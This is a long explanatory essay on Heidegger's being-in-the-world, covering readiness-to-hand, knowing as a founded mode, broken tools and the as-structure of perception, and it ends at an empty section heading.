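# Heidegger's Being-in-the-World: Can Immediate Experience Be the Foundation of a Theory of Cognition?

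## What is being-in-the-world?

Being-in-the-world (in German, *In-der-Welt-sein*) is the central concept of *Being and Time*, a 1927 book by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He used the term for what he took to be the basic condition of human life. In his view, people live and act in a familiar, meaningful setting of tools, tasks and other people, and they observe or theorise about things only against that background. He was opposing an older account in which the mind is separate from the physical world, and knowledge is a match between the mind's contents and that world.

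### The picture Heidegger opposed

The older account owes most to the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650). In a letter of 1642, Descartes wrote that he could know what was outside him only through the ideas within him. Ideas, he says in the *Meditations*, are "as it were the images of things". The "as it were" matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Theory of Ideas*, because the idea of cold or the idea of God represents something without being a visual image. Scholars disagree about how far this account fits Descartes himself. On one long-standing reading, a person who thinks of the Sun has before the mind a mental object that stands in for the Sun. On a rival reading, the thought is an act directed at the Sun itself, with nothing in between.

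Heidegger argues against the view that people perceive only a mental stand-in for the Sun. This view raises the famous problem of how they could find out whether the stand-in matches the Sun, or whether there is a Sun at all.

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) held a much subtler view. He founded phenomenology, the philosophical description of how things show up in experience, and his main theme was intentionality, the fact that every thought, wish or perception is about something. As Zahavi explains in *Edmund Husserl*, Husserl thought that an experience reaches its object through a meaning. One can think of Bilbao as the de facto capital of the Basque Country or as the city with Frank Gehry's museum. These are two meanings with one object, the city itself, and no picture of it comes in between. Perception is more direct. Someone who merely believes that a passport is in the drawer has it in mind,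 but someone who opens the drawer and looks has the passport itself in front of them.

The best-known argument for grouping Husserl with Descartes comes from Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who did most to bring Heidegger into debates about the mind and computers. In *Being-in-the-World*, Dreyfus (1990) argues that one assumption runs from Descartes through Husserl to the view of the mind as an information processor. The assumption is that some mental content has to direct a person toward an object before the person can perceive it or act on it. On Zahavi's account, Husserl is less like Descartes, since Husserl's perceiver faces the thing itself, but Dreyfus's argument needs only the shared assumption about mental content. Dreyfus adds that Heidegger never denied that people sometimes experience themselves as subjects confronting objects. Heidegger thought of this as an occasional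 condition that presupposes a more basic one.

Heidegger studied theology, science and mathematics at Freiburg before he settled on philosophy. He was Husserl's assistant from 1919 to 1923 and succeeded him in the chair at Freiburg in 1928. He dedicated *Being and Time* to Husserl "in friendship and admiration", although he had written to a friend in 1923 that Husserl was never a philosopher, "not even for one second in his life". He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933, shortly after his election as rector of the university, and remained a member until the end of the regime.

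The declared aim of *Being and Time*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, was to work out what it means for anything to be. Heidegger described everyday life to prepare for that question, and he published only about a third of what he had planned. The book is not a work of psychology, and drawing a theory of cognition from it puts it to a use he did not have in view.

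### Dasein

Heidegger calls the kind of being that each of us is *Dasein*. The word ordinarily means "existence" in German, and its two halves mean "there" and "being". He says that Dasein has some understanding of what it is to be and, connected with this, that its own existence is an issue for it. Unlike a stone, a person has a stake in what they are, and can ask "Who am I?", give an answer, and find years later that the answer has changed.

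Cerbone (2026), in *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World*, uses his own job as a professor to illustrate being-in-the-world. To understand himself as a professor, he has to understand what it is to teach a class or grade a paper, what students and deans are, and how all of this fits together in a university. Having an identity card in his wallet is not enough. So even the most personal question about oneself involves a wider setting.

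Heidegger avoided the usual German word for a human being because he did not want readers to take his inquiry for anthropology or biology. His definition mentions no body, brain or species. Human existence was his only example, but Cerbone points out that there could be others.

### What "in" and "world" mean

Scholars cite *Being and Time* by the page numbers of the German edition (SZ, for *Sein und Zeit*), which most English translations also give. At SZ 53–54, in the chapter *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein*, Heidegger discusses the word "in". Water is in a glass and a garment is in a cupboard. A bench is in a lecture room, in a university, in a city, and so on, out to the universe. In all these cases, "in" describes the position of one thing inside another.

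Dasein is in the world in the sense that it lives there, knows its way around and feels at home. As a guide, Cerbone offers similar English phrases such as "in business" or "in academia", which still apply to someone who has gone home for the evening.

Heidegger supports the distinction with an etymology from the philologist Jacob Grimm, who derived "in" from an old verb for dwelling. Heidegger's English translators, John Macquarrie and Edward Robinson, call the passage puzzling and note that Grimm had to postulate the verb. The distinction depends little on the etymology, because Heidegger also explains it with examples. The best is about a chair and a wall (SZ 55). We say that the chair touches the wall, but Heidegger says that strictly it never could, even with no gap between them, because the chair can't encounter the wall as something that already has a world can.

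Nearness works in a similar way. For someone looking at a picture across the room, the glasses on their nose are further away than the picture (SZ 107). The glasses are closer in centimetres, but the wearer does not notice them while attending to the picture.

The hyphens in "being-in-the-world" mark a single condition whose aspects one can describe in turn but cannot separate. Heidegger denies that a person first exists and then, as an extra, enters into a relationship with a world (SZ 57). He allows that human bodies take up space and that one can treat a person as a physical thing at a location, "with some right and within certain limits" (SZ 55).

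"World" is at least as ambiguous as "in", and at SZ 64–65 Heidegger lists four senses:

1. The totality of things that there are, roughly what most people now call the universe.
2. The kind of being that such things have, or a whole realm of them, as when the "world" of the mathematician means all possible objects of mathematics.
3. The setting in which someone lives, which may be the public world or a person's own home.
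4. Worldhood, the structure that makes any such setting a world.

Heidegger uses the word world without quotation marks for the setting in which someone lives, and with quotation marks for the totality of things. A physicist's complete inventory of the universe would therefore not describe the world in his sense.

There are many worlds in this sense. Cerbone's example is cooking in someone else's kitchen, where one opens many drawers that the owner would not need to open. Dreyfus thought that all these worlds belong to one. He treated the business world or the world of the child as modes of a single total system of equipment and practices, which he called *the* world. Cerbone objects that Heidegger speaks of modes of worldhood, not modes of one world. He compares worlds to languages. English and Chinese are both languages, and translators can move between them, but they are not parts of a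 larger language. Judging by the wording of SZ 65, Cerbone seems to be right.

### The hammer

Heidegger's own illustrations come mostly from workshops. For a carpenter nailing boards to the frame of a house, a hammer makes sense only along with nails to drive and boards to fasten. Heidegger calls connections of this kind "references". At SZ 84 he follows them from the hammer to hammering, then to making something fast, to protection against bad weather, and finally to shelter for Dasein. The series ends there because people want shelter for the sake of a way of living, not as a tool for some further job.

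The carpenter's work thus involves the future occupant before the two have met. Heidegger makes the same point about clothes and shoes (SZ 70–71). The maker cuts them to fit the person who will wear them, and even mass-produced ones are made for a wearer, though an average one. Other people are therefore part of the workshop even when the carpenter works alone.

Heidegger says that, strictly, there "is" no such thing as *an* equipment (SZ 68), because a tool is what it is only in relation to other tools and to the tasks they serve. If nobody had ever built anything, an object shaped like a hammer would be just metal on a stick. The world is the connected whole of tools, tasks, roles and purposes in which such an object can be a hammer.

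Within that whole the hammer can show up in different ways. As long as the work goes smoothly, it is *ready-to-hand*. The carpenter pays attention to the boards and the wall, and the hammer, as Heidegger puts it, withdraws (SZ 69). Heidegger thinks people encounter a hammer most truly as what it is when they use it this way, since no amount of staring at it will reveal how it handles. Using things also has its own kind of sight, which he calls circumspection (*Umsicht*), a practical awareness of the surroundings that guides the work without singling anything out for study.

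Heidegger calls things *unready-to-hand* when they are damaged, missing or in the way (SZ 73–74). The head of the hammer comes loose, the nails run out, or a pile of tiles blocks the way to the wall. The carpenter notices these things because they do not serve the work. With the nails gone, the hammer lies unused, and it becomes obvious what it was for and what it needed. Heidegger attaches great weight to such moments because they bring into view the whole workshop, which the carpenter had been relying on without looking at it (SZ 75).

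The hammer is *present-at-hand* when somebody looks at it as an object with properties, such as a wooden handle, a steel head and a weight of 600 grams. A broken hammer is not yet present-at-hand in this sense. Heidegger writes that presence-at-hand "announces itself" in the broken tool but then withdraws again, because the carpenter still sees a hammer in need of repair (SZ 73).

These terms apply well beyond tools. To a sailor the wind is wind in the sails, and to a forester the wood is timber (SZ 70). Heidegger denies that the wind is really moving air to which the sailor adds usefulness. In his view, things do not turn up first as bare objects and then receive a "subjective colouring" (SZ 71). Whether this is justified depends on his arguments that detached knowing derives from practical involvement.

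English translations of Heidegger's terms vary. "Ready-to-hand" and "present-at-hand" come from Macquarrie and Robinson's 1962 translation of *Being and Time*, the first full one in English. Joan Stambaugh's translation followed in 1996, and the newest, by Cyril Welch, in 2026. Progressive Geographies' *Heidegger, Space and the New Translation of Being and Time* (2026) sets passages from the different versions side by side. Mark Wrathall prefers "available" and "occurrent", the terms used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Heidegger.

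| German | Macquarrie and Robinson | Stambaugh | Welch | Wrathall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dasein* | Dasein | Da-sein | being-there | Dasein |
| *zuhanden* | ready-to-hand | at hand | at hand | available |
| *vorhanden* | present-at-hand | objectively present | on hand | occurrent |

Wrathall's terms sound more natural in some cases. People use the sun to tell the time and warm their houses, so it is plainly available to them, but it sounds odd to call it ready-to-hand. The older terms are still the most common in discussions of cognition and technology.

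### Knowing and cognition

Heidegger says that knowing is a *founded mode* of being-in-the-world (SZ 59–62). A founded mode, an idea he took over from Husserl, is a way of relating to things that depends on a more basic way and modifies it. Heidegger uses "knowing" (*Erkennen*) narrowly, to mean determining the nature of the present-at-hand by observing it (SZ 61). Somebody who weighs a hammer and writes down the result is knowing in this sense, but a carpenter swinging it is not. The carpenter still has know-how, and Heidegger grants that putting things to use has "its own kind of 'knowledge'" (SZ 67).

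*Cognition*, as cognitive scientists use the word, is much broader. It includes perception, memory, skill and language as well as reasoning, so driving a nail involves plenty of cognition. Even Dreyfus (2002), who defends the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty against orthodox cognitive science in *Intelligence without representation*, counts learning and skilful action as the most basic forms of intelligent behaviour.

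Heidegger believed that one sort of cognition, detached observation, depends on another, skilled involvement. Confusing "knowing" with "cognition" turns "knowing is secondary" into the claim that people use hammers before they perceive or remember anything, which is false and not what he believed.

Many cognitive scientists could accept that. A psychologist may agree that children handle spoons long before they can describe them, and still hold that handling a spoon requires representations, which are internal states that stand for the spoon and can be right or wrong about it. The dispute is over a further claim, which Dreyfus defends, that skilled involvement can do without representations altogether, and that claim needs separate arguments.

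The standard translation makes it easy to confuse the narrow and broad senses of "cognition". Macquarrie and Robinson usually write "knowing", but they write "bare perceptual cognition" at SZ 67, and at SZ 71 they have Heidegger call "cognition" a founded mode. He means the narrow sense in both places.

Heidegger allows that knowing can develop independently and, as science, take over guiding people's dealings with the world (SZ 62), so calling it secondary does not mean it is inferior.

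This account raises three questions. The first is whether detached knowing depends on practical involvement or merely tends to come later. The second is whether perception is already interpretation, so that people see a door *as* a door without first seeing a brown rectangle. Heidegger made a similar claim to his students as early as 1919, using the lectern in front of them as his example. The third is what follows for computational accounts of intelligence, which hold that intelligence consists in computation or that computation can produce it. Dreyfus concluded that being-in-the-world can be neither represented nor formalised, and that both points were problems for the computer model of the mind. But in 1990 he was writing about systems of logically independent symbols, and his objection may not apply to trained neural networks.

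## Why does Heidegger hold that knowing depends on practical involvement?

In section 13 of *Being and Time* (SZ 59–62), Heidegger argues that knowing is a founded mode. He first attacks the idea that knowledge is something inside the mind, then describes how people come to observe things. In section 69, he asks how science arises, and his answer rules out what looks like the most natural reading of the earlier passage.

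### The argument of section 13

Set out in steps, the argument in *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein* runs like this:

1. When someone knows something about a mountain, the knowing is not in the mountain. It belongs to the person.
2. Nobody can observe it in the person either, as one can observe height or hair colour. Philosophers conclude that it must be "inside".
3. This creates a riddle. The knower has to get out of an inner sphere to reach an outer object, or else know the object without ever getting out.
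4. Philosophers cannot solve the riddle, because they have never explained the word "inside". They insist that the mind is not a box or a cabinet, but when somebody asks what it is instead, "silence reigns" (SZ 60).
5. The knower is in fact Dasein, and Dasein never starts out enclosed. It is always already "outside", among things in a world that it is familiar with (SZ 62).
6. Most of the time Dasein is busy with these things. To find out what something is like by observing it, Dasein has to hold back from making and handling things and merely linger with them (SZ 61).
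7. Things then show up only in the way they look. Dasein can now examine them, describe them, put the description into propositions and remember it.
8. So knowing does not create a connection between a person and the world. It gives a new form to a connection that was there already.

Heidegger draws the same conclusion about thought and memory. Someone who only thinks about a thing is still out among things, and so is someone who forgets it or is wrong about it. Heidegger therefore denies that a person goes out, grasps something and carries the "booty" back to the "cabinet" of consciousness (SZ 62).

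The steps about the inner sphere establish less than Heidegger wants. They show that talk of an "inside" is obscure and that the riddle arises only for people who accept it. But a defender of the inner sphere could reply that the riddle is just unsolved, since a riddle can be hard without resting on a mistake. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 5, which Heidegger supports with a description rather than a proof. He asks readers to notice that the description fits their own dealings with things.

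Dreyfus grants that when people act with effort and attention, they do experience something like a mind making a body move, as the American philosopher John Searle describes. But he thinks Searle, who describes deliberate action well, wrongly treats it as the model for all action. Someone pacing up and down while thinking, for example, has no such experience of effort.

### What "founded" means

Step 6 is easy to misread. Heidegger writes that observation requires a "deficiency" in our dealings with the world, and that once we stop producing and manipulating, lingering is the only way of being-in that remains. This makes it sound as if looking were whatever is left when doing stops. The philosopher Simon Critchley reads it this way, explaining "founded" as "deficient" in a passage from his book *Heidegger Thinking* that the online essay *World* quotes.

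Heidegger later rejected that reading in a marginal note in his own copy of *Being and Time*. Joan Stambaugh's translation prints the note at the foot of the page. He wrote that looking at something "has its own origin" and does not come about merely by looking away, which is its consequence. A person stops seeing the hammer as a tool because they have begun to look at it differently, and the pause in the work does not explain this new way of looking.

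The note cannot settle what he meant in 1927 because, according to Dreyfus, Heidegger used these margins both to correct misunderstandings and to criticise the book from the standpoint of his later thought. But he had already argued in the book itself, in the chapter *Temporality and Everydayness*, that stopping work is not enough to produce theory. A worker who puts down the tools may be inspecting the job or checking what he has done so far. He is no longer using anything, but he is still entirely taken up with the work (SZ 357–358).

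The claim that knowing is "founded" on practical involvement can be read in at least three ways. On a developmental reading, involvement comes before knowing in a child's life or in human history. On a dependence reading, there could be no knowing without involvement, whichever came first. On a meaning reading, people can understand what a bare object with properties is only by starting from things in use and leaving something out.

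The dependence reading fits Heidegger's words best. Husserl had used the term "founded" for cases where one thing can exist only as part of a whole that also contains another. A colour, for example, needs some expanse to cover, but the expanse does not have to exist first. In section 69 Heidegger says he is asking which conditions are necessary for anyone to do research at all, not about the history of science (SZ 357). So a finding that infants stare at objects before they can grasp them would not refute him.

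Two things can depend on each other in Husserl's sense, however, as the colour and expanse of a visible patch do. To make knowing secondary, Heidegger also has to show that involvement can exist without knowing, and for this he relies on his descriptions of tools in use.

The meaning reading also has some support. Heidegger calls nature, as the physicist understands it, a "limiting case" of the things we meet in the world, and says that we reach it by depriving the world of its worldhood (SZ 65). He also says that knowing must first "penetrate beyond" the ready-to-hand to reach what is merely present-at-hand (SZ 71).

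Strictly, section 13 makes knowing depend on being-in-the-world, which covers more than manual work. Heidegger's list of everyday concerns includes discussing and considering as well as producing (SZ 56–57). The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal took him to be putting practice ahead of theory. Dreyfus replies by citing lectures from 1928, in which Heidegger looks for a common root of both. In those lectures, acting and observing both presuppose that we already understand things as being there to deal with. "Practical involvement" is a little too narrow a name for this familiarity, though it describes its usual form.

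Heidegger does not think that steel depends on hammers. At SZ 71 he considers the objection that nothing could be ready-to-hand if nothing were present-at-hand, so readiness-to-hand must be founded on presence-at-hand. He asks whether this follows and leaves the question open, but his distinction between a thing and its way of being suggests an answer. A hammer cannot exist without its material, but someone may still have to understand the hammer before they can see it as merely a piece of material.

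### Broken tools

Heidegger draws two arguments from tools that fail. One starts from how quickly we understand the failure. As soon as a carpenter misses a nail, the whole workshop comes into view, and "not as something never seen before" (SZ 75). None of this is inferred, so Heidegger concludes that the carpenter must already have understood the workshop while paying it no attention.

Heidegger's other argument is that even the sharpest and most persistent perception of a thing could never discover that a tool is damaged (SZ 354). Dreyfus illustrates this with a radio that gives out only static. For its owner, the radio has stopped working, but the electrons inside it still obey the laws of physics. Someone who merely registered the sound would have no reason to call it a fault.

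Heidegger is right that damage exists only in relation to a purpose. An engineer can see a hairline crack in an axle that nobody has driven on, but the crack is a fault only because axles have to bear loads, and she knows that. The example doesn't establish how she learned what axles are for. She may have learned it by driving cars or by reading a manual. If she read it, her knowledge of the fault depends on another piece of knowledge. The argument also covers only faults. It does not show that she needs any purpose to know what the axle weighs.

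Quick understanding also has a rival explanation. Many psychologists would say that the carpenter had stored expectations about his tools and that the missing nail violated one of them. Heidegger partly answers this by arguing that if our dealings were just a series of experiences, however closely associated, nothing could ever strike us as unusable (SZ 355). For something to disrupt our work, we must already connect what we are working with to what we are aiming at. This argument is effective against theories that treat the mind as a chain of associated impressions, but it is compatible with theories that give the mind goals and plans, as Searle's does. Experimenters have since studied what changes when a tool fails, and their results bear more on Heidegger's description of such failures than on this argument.

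Dreyfus builds a larger account on breakdown. When a doorknob turns smoothly, we simply leave the room. When it sticks, we find ourselves *trying* to turn it and *expecting* the door to open. We then become subjects facing an object, a division that was absent before the knob stuck and that becomes more complete as the trouble gets worse. If he is right, something like the traditional mind appears at breakdown, against a background of skill that it did not create.

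He admits that this gives breakdown more importance than the immediate text warrants. Heidegger keeps stressing that a broken tool is still a tool. He comes closest to Dreyfus's picture when he describes someone standing helplessly in front of equipment that is useless without the missing piece. His translators observe that this is the only case in which he says the equipment is just present-at-hand and no more.

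### Adding value to bare things

A philosopher could accept everything Heidegger says about workshops and still want to start with matter. Descartes had argued that the real nature of a body is its extension in length, breadth and depth. Hardness does not belong to it, since if bodies always drew back as fast as our hands approached them, we would never feel anything hard, yet they would still be bodies (SZ 91). One could then add layers to extension, first colour and hardness, then qualities such as "beautiful" or "useful". A hammer would be a lump of matter with some value added. Heidegger admits that this seems easy to do (SZ 99).

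Heidegger has three objections to the view that a hammer is a lump of matter with a value added. First, the value is just one more property, so the hammer remains an object with properties, and this doesn't explain how it is there for someone using it. Second, it is unclear what it means for a thing to be "invested" with a value, and philosophers who talk this way rarely explain it. The third and best objection is that to reconstruct the hammer from a thing "with its skin off", as he puts it, one has to know which values to add, and one knows that only by already understanding hammers (SZ 99–100).

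Heidegger already held this view in his 1919 lectures, where he contrasted "it worlds", his phrase for the way a familiar thing belongs to a whole setting, with "it values". Cerbone says Heidegger disliked the second phrase partly because it suggests that a person starts out cut off from the world and then assigns values to the things in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that things in use and physical objects do not divide up in the same way, so there need not be one physical object for each useful thing. A pack of cards is one thing to a player and fifty-two pieces of card to someone counting objects. If the units differ, it is hard to say which object the value should be attached to.

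None of this rules out a more careful reconstruction. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains what an item is for by its history. Roughly, a hammer is for driving nails because earlier hammers drove nails and people copied them for that reason. This account adds no mysterious value, and the facts it cites are relations between many things, as Heidegger thinks they should be. Heidegger anticipated something like this. He allows that one can describe the workshop formally as a system of relations, but warns that the description may lose what matters in them (SZ 88). He does not prove that it does. Dreyfus later used the value argument against artificial intelligence, where its strength matters a good deal.

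Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of the meaning reading. It would show that nobody can explain usefulness in terms of bare objects, but not that we understand bare objects in terms of usefulness, since the two might be equally basic. Heidegger concedes that there is "some phenomenal justification" for treating extension as a basic feature of things (SZ 101).

### The heavy hammer

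Heidegger's best example, in section 69, is a carpenter who picks up a hammer and says that it is too heavy. He means that it is wrong for this job, and the sensible response is to hand him another. He might also say "The hammer is heavy", meaning that it will be hard work to use. This meaning is easier to hear in German, where *schwer* means both "heavy" and "difficult".

The same sentence can also mean that the hammer has weight. It presses on whatever lies beneath it and falls if somebody takes the support away. The speaker is now describing a body with mass, subject to the law of gravity. "Too heavy" no longer makes sense, because a mass as such cannot be too great or too small (SZ 360–361). The hammer also no longer has a place where it belongs. In the workshop it belongs on a certain hook and can be in the wrong place, but for physics it has only a position, a "world-point" no different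 from any other (SZ 361–362).

Heidegger says that the speaker now sees the hammer "in a new way", as present-at-hand. Distance does not explain the change, since the speaker may still be holding the hammer, and he is doing more than ignoring the fact that it is a tool. Heidegger calls the change a changeover in the understanding of being, by which he means a change in what counts as a thing of the relevant kind and in what one can sensibly ask about it.

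Heidegger thinks that mathematical physics made such a change on a large scale. Its founders succeeded because they decided in advance what nature was to consist of, namely matter in motion, with measurable forces, places and times, and not because they respected facts more than others did or because they used mathematics. Nothing could count as a fact or be tested by experiment until they had decided this. For this reason he writes that there are in principle no "bare facts" (SZ 362).

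This is a good argument that physics rests on a prior understanding, but a weaker one that it rests on the use of tools. The hammer example begins in a workshop, so the physical description naturally comes second. Astronomers, however, can find an asteroid, track it and calculate its mass without anyone ever having used it. Heidegger would have to say that they depend on their familiarity with the world in general, including telescopes and observatories, and not on any earlier use of the asteroid. I think this claim is more defensible anyway, but it means that going from using a thing to studying it is one example of how we come to know things, not the only way.

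Heidegger himself says that science has its own practical involvement. Experimenters build complicated apparatus, microscopists prepare specimens, archaeologists dig, and even the most abstract theorist handles something to write with (SZ 358). He concludes that it is far from obvious where the boundary between theoretical and "atheoretical" behaviour runs. A practised microscopist notices the microscope no more than a carpenter notices the hammer, so the fact that laboratory work is practical would not count against his view.

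In physics, objects show up in a detached way, though the researchers can be as busy as anyone. Other sciences do not need this detachment. An economist can study tools as tools, and a biographer can study the surroundings in which someone lived, without treating them as masses at positions (SZ 361). The changeover belongs to physics and related sciences, and Heidegger does not define science by it.

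All this favours the dependence reading. Every measurement anyone has made relied on someone's skill with instruments, so human science depends on practical familiarity. This is the claim Heidegger needs, since he is describing Dasein. His evidence does not show whether a different kind of knower could manage without such familiarity.

### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

It would be odd to call knowledge secondary if the carpenter's skill itself consisted of knowing facts, because involvement would then contain knowledge from the start. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that skill does not consist of knowing facts. If acting intelligently always required one to consider a fact first, then considering that fact, which one can also do well or badly, would require considering another, and so on without end.

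Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the question in *Knowing How* (2001). They start from the grammar of sentences about knowing where the station is or when the train leaves. To know such a thing is to know some fact that answers the question, and they see no reason to treat "how" differently. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. She also has to grasp this fact in a practical manner, because she could learn it by watching a video of herself and still fall off. They answer Ryle by pointing out that people use their knowledge of facts without considering them. Someone who leaves a room knows that turning the knob will open the door, and turns it automatically. Heidegger's example of everyday dealings, using the latch to open the door, is almost the same (SZ 67).

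Critics attacked both parts of the account. John Koethe objected in 2002 that a practical grasp of a fact seems to be the same thing as know-how. Ian Rumfitt pointed out in 2003 that the grammar varies between languages, and that French puts *savoir* directly before a verb, with no word for "how". German speakers usually say that someone *can* swim. Grammar alone is therefore unlikely to decide the matter. Heidegger explains what he means by understanding by appealing to the everyday sense of being able to manage something (SZ 143).

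Dreyfus gives a different argument, based on promises. Everyone knows that one should keep a promise, other things being equal. Illness is an excuse for breaking one, and so is finding out that the promised act would hurt the person who asked for it. But nobody could list all the excuses or say exactly what "equal" means. Dreyfus infers that our grasp of the rule lies in shared practices, not in further rules. This counts against the idea that skill consists of rules that one could write down. But Stanley and Williamson do not need that idea. They can say that a person knows that it is all right to break this promise on this occasion.

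Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, the damage to Heidegger's view is limited. Hannah's practical grasp of her way of riding is not "knowing" in his narrow sense, so he could accept that its object is a fact and still maintain that detached observation depends on it. The result would be worse for Dreyfus, who holds that skill involves no representation at all. Which side is right depends largely on whether anyone can explain the practical way of grasping a fact without mentioning abilities. Stanley and Williamson say that grasping a fact in this way brings complex dispositions with it. If those dispositions are what explain the grasp, Heidegger's claim that knowing depends on practical involvement still holds, though stated in their terms.

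### Does the view answer the sceptic or ignore him?

Heidegger raises the most obvious objection to section 13 in the section itself. The objection is that if the knower is already out among things, "the problem of knowledge is nullified" (SZ 61), because Heidegger has assumed what philosophers were trying to prove. He replies brusquely that the objection again takes the inner sphere for granted, and he asks what higher authority is to decide that there must be a problem of knowledge in that form.

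Cerbone compares this with an argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore. Kant had called it a scandal that philosophy still had no proof of things outside us. Moore offered one by holding up his hands and arguing that since here is one hand and here is another, there are external things. A sceptic will say that Moore has no right to his premises. Heidegger's remark that the question of an external world "makes no sense" when Dasein raises it (SZ 202) can sound equally dogmatic.

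Cerbone thinks that Heidegger's argument differs from Moore's. Moore argues from particular things to a world, and Heidegger thinks this is the wrong way round. Heidegger claims only that "Here is a hand" means something, not that there is a hand. The sceptic has to agree, since otherwise there would be nothing to doubt. But a hand or a hammer means something only within a world, in the sense of a familiar setting, so the sceptic relies on the world to ask whether there is one.

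The argument is good as far as it goes, but it is less clear that it answers the sceptic's question, which is about "world" in quotation marks, the totality of things. Someone who has dreamed all their life of workshops would find hammers as meaningful as a carpenter does. Barry Stroud objected more generally in *Transcendental Arguments* (1968) that arguments of this type may show that we have to believe in a world, or think in terms of one, without showing that the belief is true. Heidegger holds that whenever a world is disclosed to Dasein, things within it have been discovered too (SZ 203), but a sceptic will question this step. His treatment of delusion as one more way of being-in does not help us tell which of our experiences are delusions.

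Heidegger does better against the sceptic who begins with inner experiences and demands to know how we get from them to outer things. Kant accepted that starting point and argued that we could not order our inner experiences in time unless something permanent existed outside us. Heidegger thinks Kant conceded too much, because an experience such as noticing a bird through the window and remembering to fill the feeder already involves birds, windows and feeders. In 1919 Heidegger had allowed that, with effort, one could reduce the sight of a lectern to a mere sensation of brown, though nothing of the lectern's world would be left in it. Cerbone argues that he should not have allowed even this, because identifying a sensation as brown already draws on a meaningful world. If Cerbone is right, the sceptic has no neutral inner data to start from. But he is right only if we never experience anything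 before we take it as something.

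## Is interpretation already part of perception?

Heidegger thinks that in ordinary life we never experience a thing before we take it as something. He argues for this in sections 31 to 34 of *Being and Time*, in the chapter *Being-in as Such*. By "interpretation" he means something quicker and more practical than looking at a brown rectangle, wondering what it could be and concluding that it is a door. It grows out of what he calls understanding.

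### Taking something as something

For Heidegger, to understand something is to be able to manage it. Someone who understands a kitchen knows what they can do there, such as boil water or feed six people, without needing to have any of this in mind. Heidegger calls this openness to possibilities "projection" and says it has nothing to do with following a thought-out plan (SZ 145). Understanding always comes with a mood, and moods affect what people can notice. He argues that if nothing could matter to us, we could never find anything threatening, however much we sensed or stared (SZ 137).

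Interpretation (*Auslegung*) is the working out of this understanding. Heidegger's examples are preparing, repairing and improving things (SZ 148–149). A cook who opens a drawer of knives and picks out the serrated one for the bread has interpreted it, even without thinking about it. The cook has used a familiarity with knives and bread, without acquiring any new information. In *Heidegger's doctrine of meaning*, Sheehan objects to the translation "interpretation" because in English it usually means commentary on a text or artwork. Heidegger is often just describing the use of a thing to do something.

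In picking the knife for the bread, the cook takes it *as* a bread knife. Heidegger calls this the structure of "something as something", or the as-structure. He says we see a thing "as a table, a door, a carriage, or a bridge" and need not make any statement about it (SZ 149).

Heidegger argues that even when we merely see the things closest to us, our seeing already has the structure of interpretation, because we see them as something. He is answering the objection that we can also merely see a thing, without any "as", and that the "as" comes later. He says that seeing without the "as" requires "a certain readjustment". We can stare at a door until we see only a shape, but then we no longer understand it.

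Heidegger calls staring a *privation* of ordinary seeing, meaning a lack that one can describe only by mentioning what is missing, as blindness is a lack of sight. Similarly, when a person repeats a word until it becomes a mere sound, the meaningless sound takes some effort to reach and comes after the meaningful word. Heidegger thinks philosophers who start from bare sensations mistake a late and unusual result for the beginning of perception.

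An opponent could answer that there is also a bare stage at the beginning, but that it passes too quickly to notice. Heidegger answers much as he did about values. He says we do not throw a "signification" over "some naked thing", because the door already has a place in a world that we understand, and interpretation only brings this out (SZ 150). That is a good reply to anyone who says they experience the bare stage. It does not refute a psychologist who believes in early processing below awareness, but Heidegger's claim is about experience and doesn't have to exclude such processing. Experimenters have since tried to measure what observers pick up first.

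### What every interpretation brings with it

Heidegger concludes that interpretation is "never a presuppositionless apprehending" of what is in front of us (SZ 150). He calls what we bring to it the fore-structure and divides it into fore-having, fore-sight and fore-conception, all of which someone has when looking over a second-hand bicycle.

Fore-having (*Vorhabe*) is prior familiarity with the whole that the thing belongs to. The buyer knows about riding, traffic, rain and thieves, but hardly thinks about any of this in the shop. Heidegger says such familiarity sinks back into the background even after somebody has spelled it out.

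Fore-sight (*Vorsicht*) is the angle from which one approaches the thing. The buyer, who wants to ride to work, looks at the brakes and mudguards, whereas a collector would look for the maker's badge. *Vorsicht* ordinarily means "caution", but Heidegger uses it for whatever "takes the first cut" out of what one already understands. His translators compare this to cutting the first slice of a loaf.

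Fore-conception (*Vorgriff*) is the set of concepts one is ready to apply to the thing, in this case "frame size", "worn chain" or "too expensive". Heidegger says that one can draw such concepts from the thing itself or force the thing into concepts that conflict with its way of being. For example, a buyer would force bicycles into the wrong concepts by judging them by the standards of cars and finding them all underpowered.

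Leung shows in *Heidegger's Concept of Fore-Structure and Textual Interpretation* that Heidegger arrived at this division gradually. In his lectures of 1922 and the summer of 1923 he mentioned only fore-having and fore-conception, and he added fore-sight the following winter. Leung also points out that Heidegger applied the scheme to *Being and Time* itself. Dasein is the book's fore-having, existence is its fore-sight, and the structure of existence is its fore-conception (SZ 310–311). Heidegger therefore does not claim to describe everyday life without presuppositions.

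### Hearing a motorcycle

Heidegger's most vivid evidence is about hearing. He says we first hear "the creaking waggon, the motor-cycle", never noises. We hear a column on the march, the north wind, a woodpecker tapping, the fire crackling (SZ 163). Hearing a "pure noise" takes "a very artificial and complicated frame of mind" (SZ 164).

Heidegger also points out that when people around us speak a foreign language, we hear words we cannot understand, not a multitude of tones. If hearing started with raw sound to which the mind then added meaning, a listener with no meaning to add should hear only the raw sound. A defender of this theory could reply that the listener adds just enough meaning to recognise speech, but then it becomes hard to find any ordinary case in which people hear raw sound alone.

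Heidegger's "never" may still be too strong. A bang in the night can wake someone who has no idea what it was. Heidegger could reply that they hear it as something in the house, or at least as something that shouldn't be there, and the usual response ("What was that?") fits this. But the example shows that taking something as something can be very indefinite.

Heidegger's examples concern what listeners notice. They do not suggest that anyone hears a motorcycle before the ear responds to changes in air pressure. They also support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He says they show that Dasein dwells among the ready-to-hand, but a woodpecker is not equipment, and most people who hear the north wind are not using it to sail. The examples show only that we hear things that make sense in a familiar world, which may include things that have no use.

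### From the hammer to the statement

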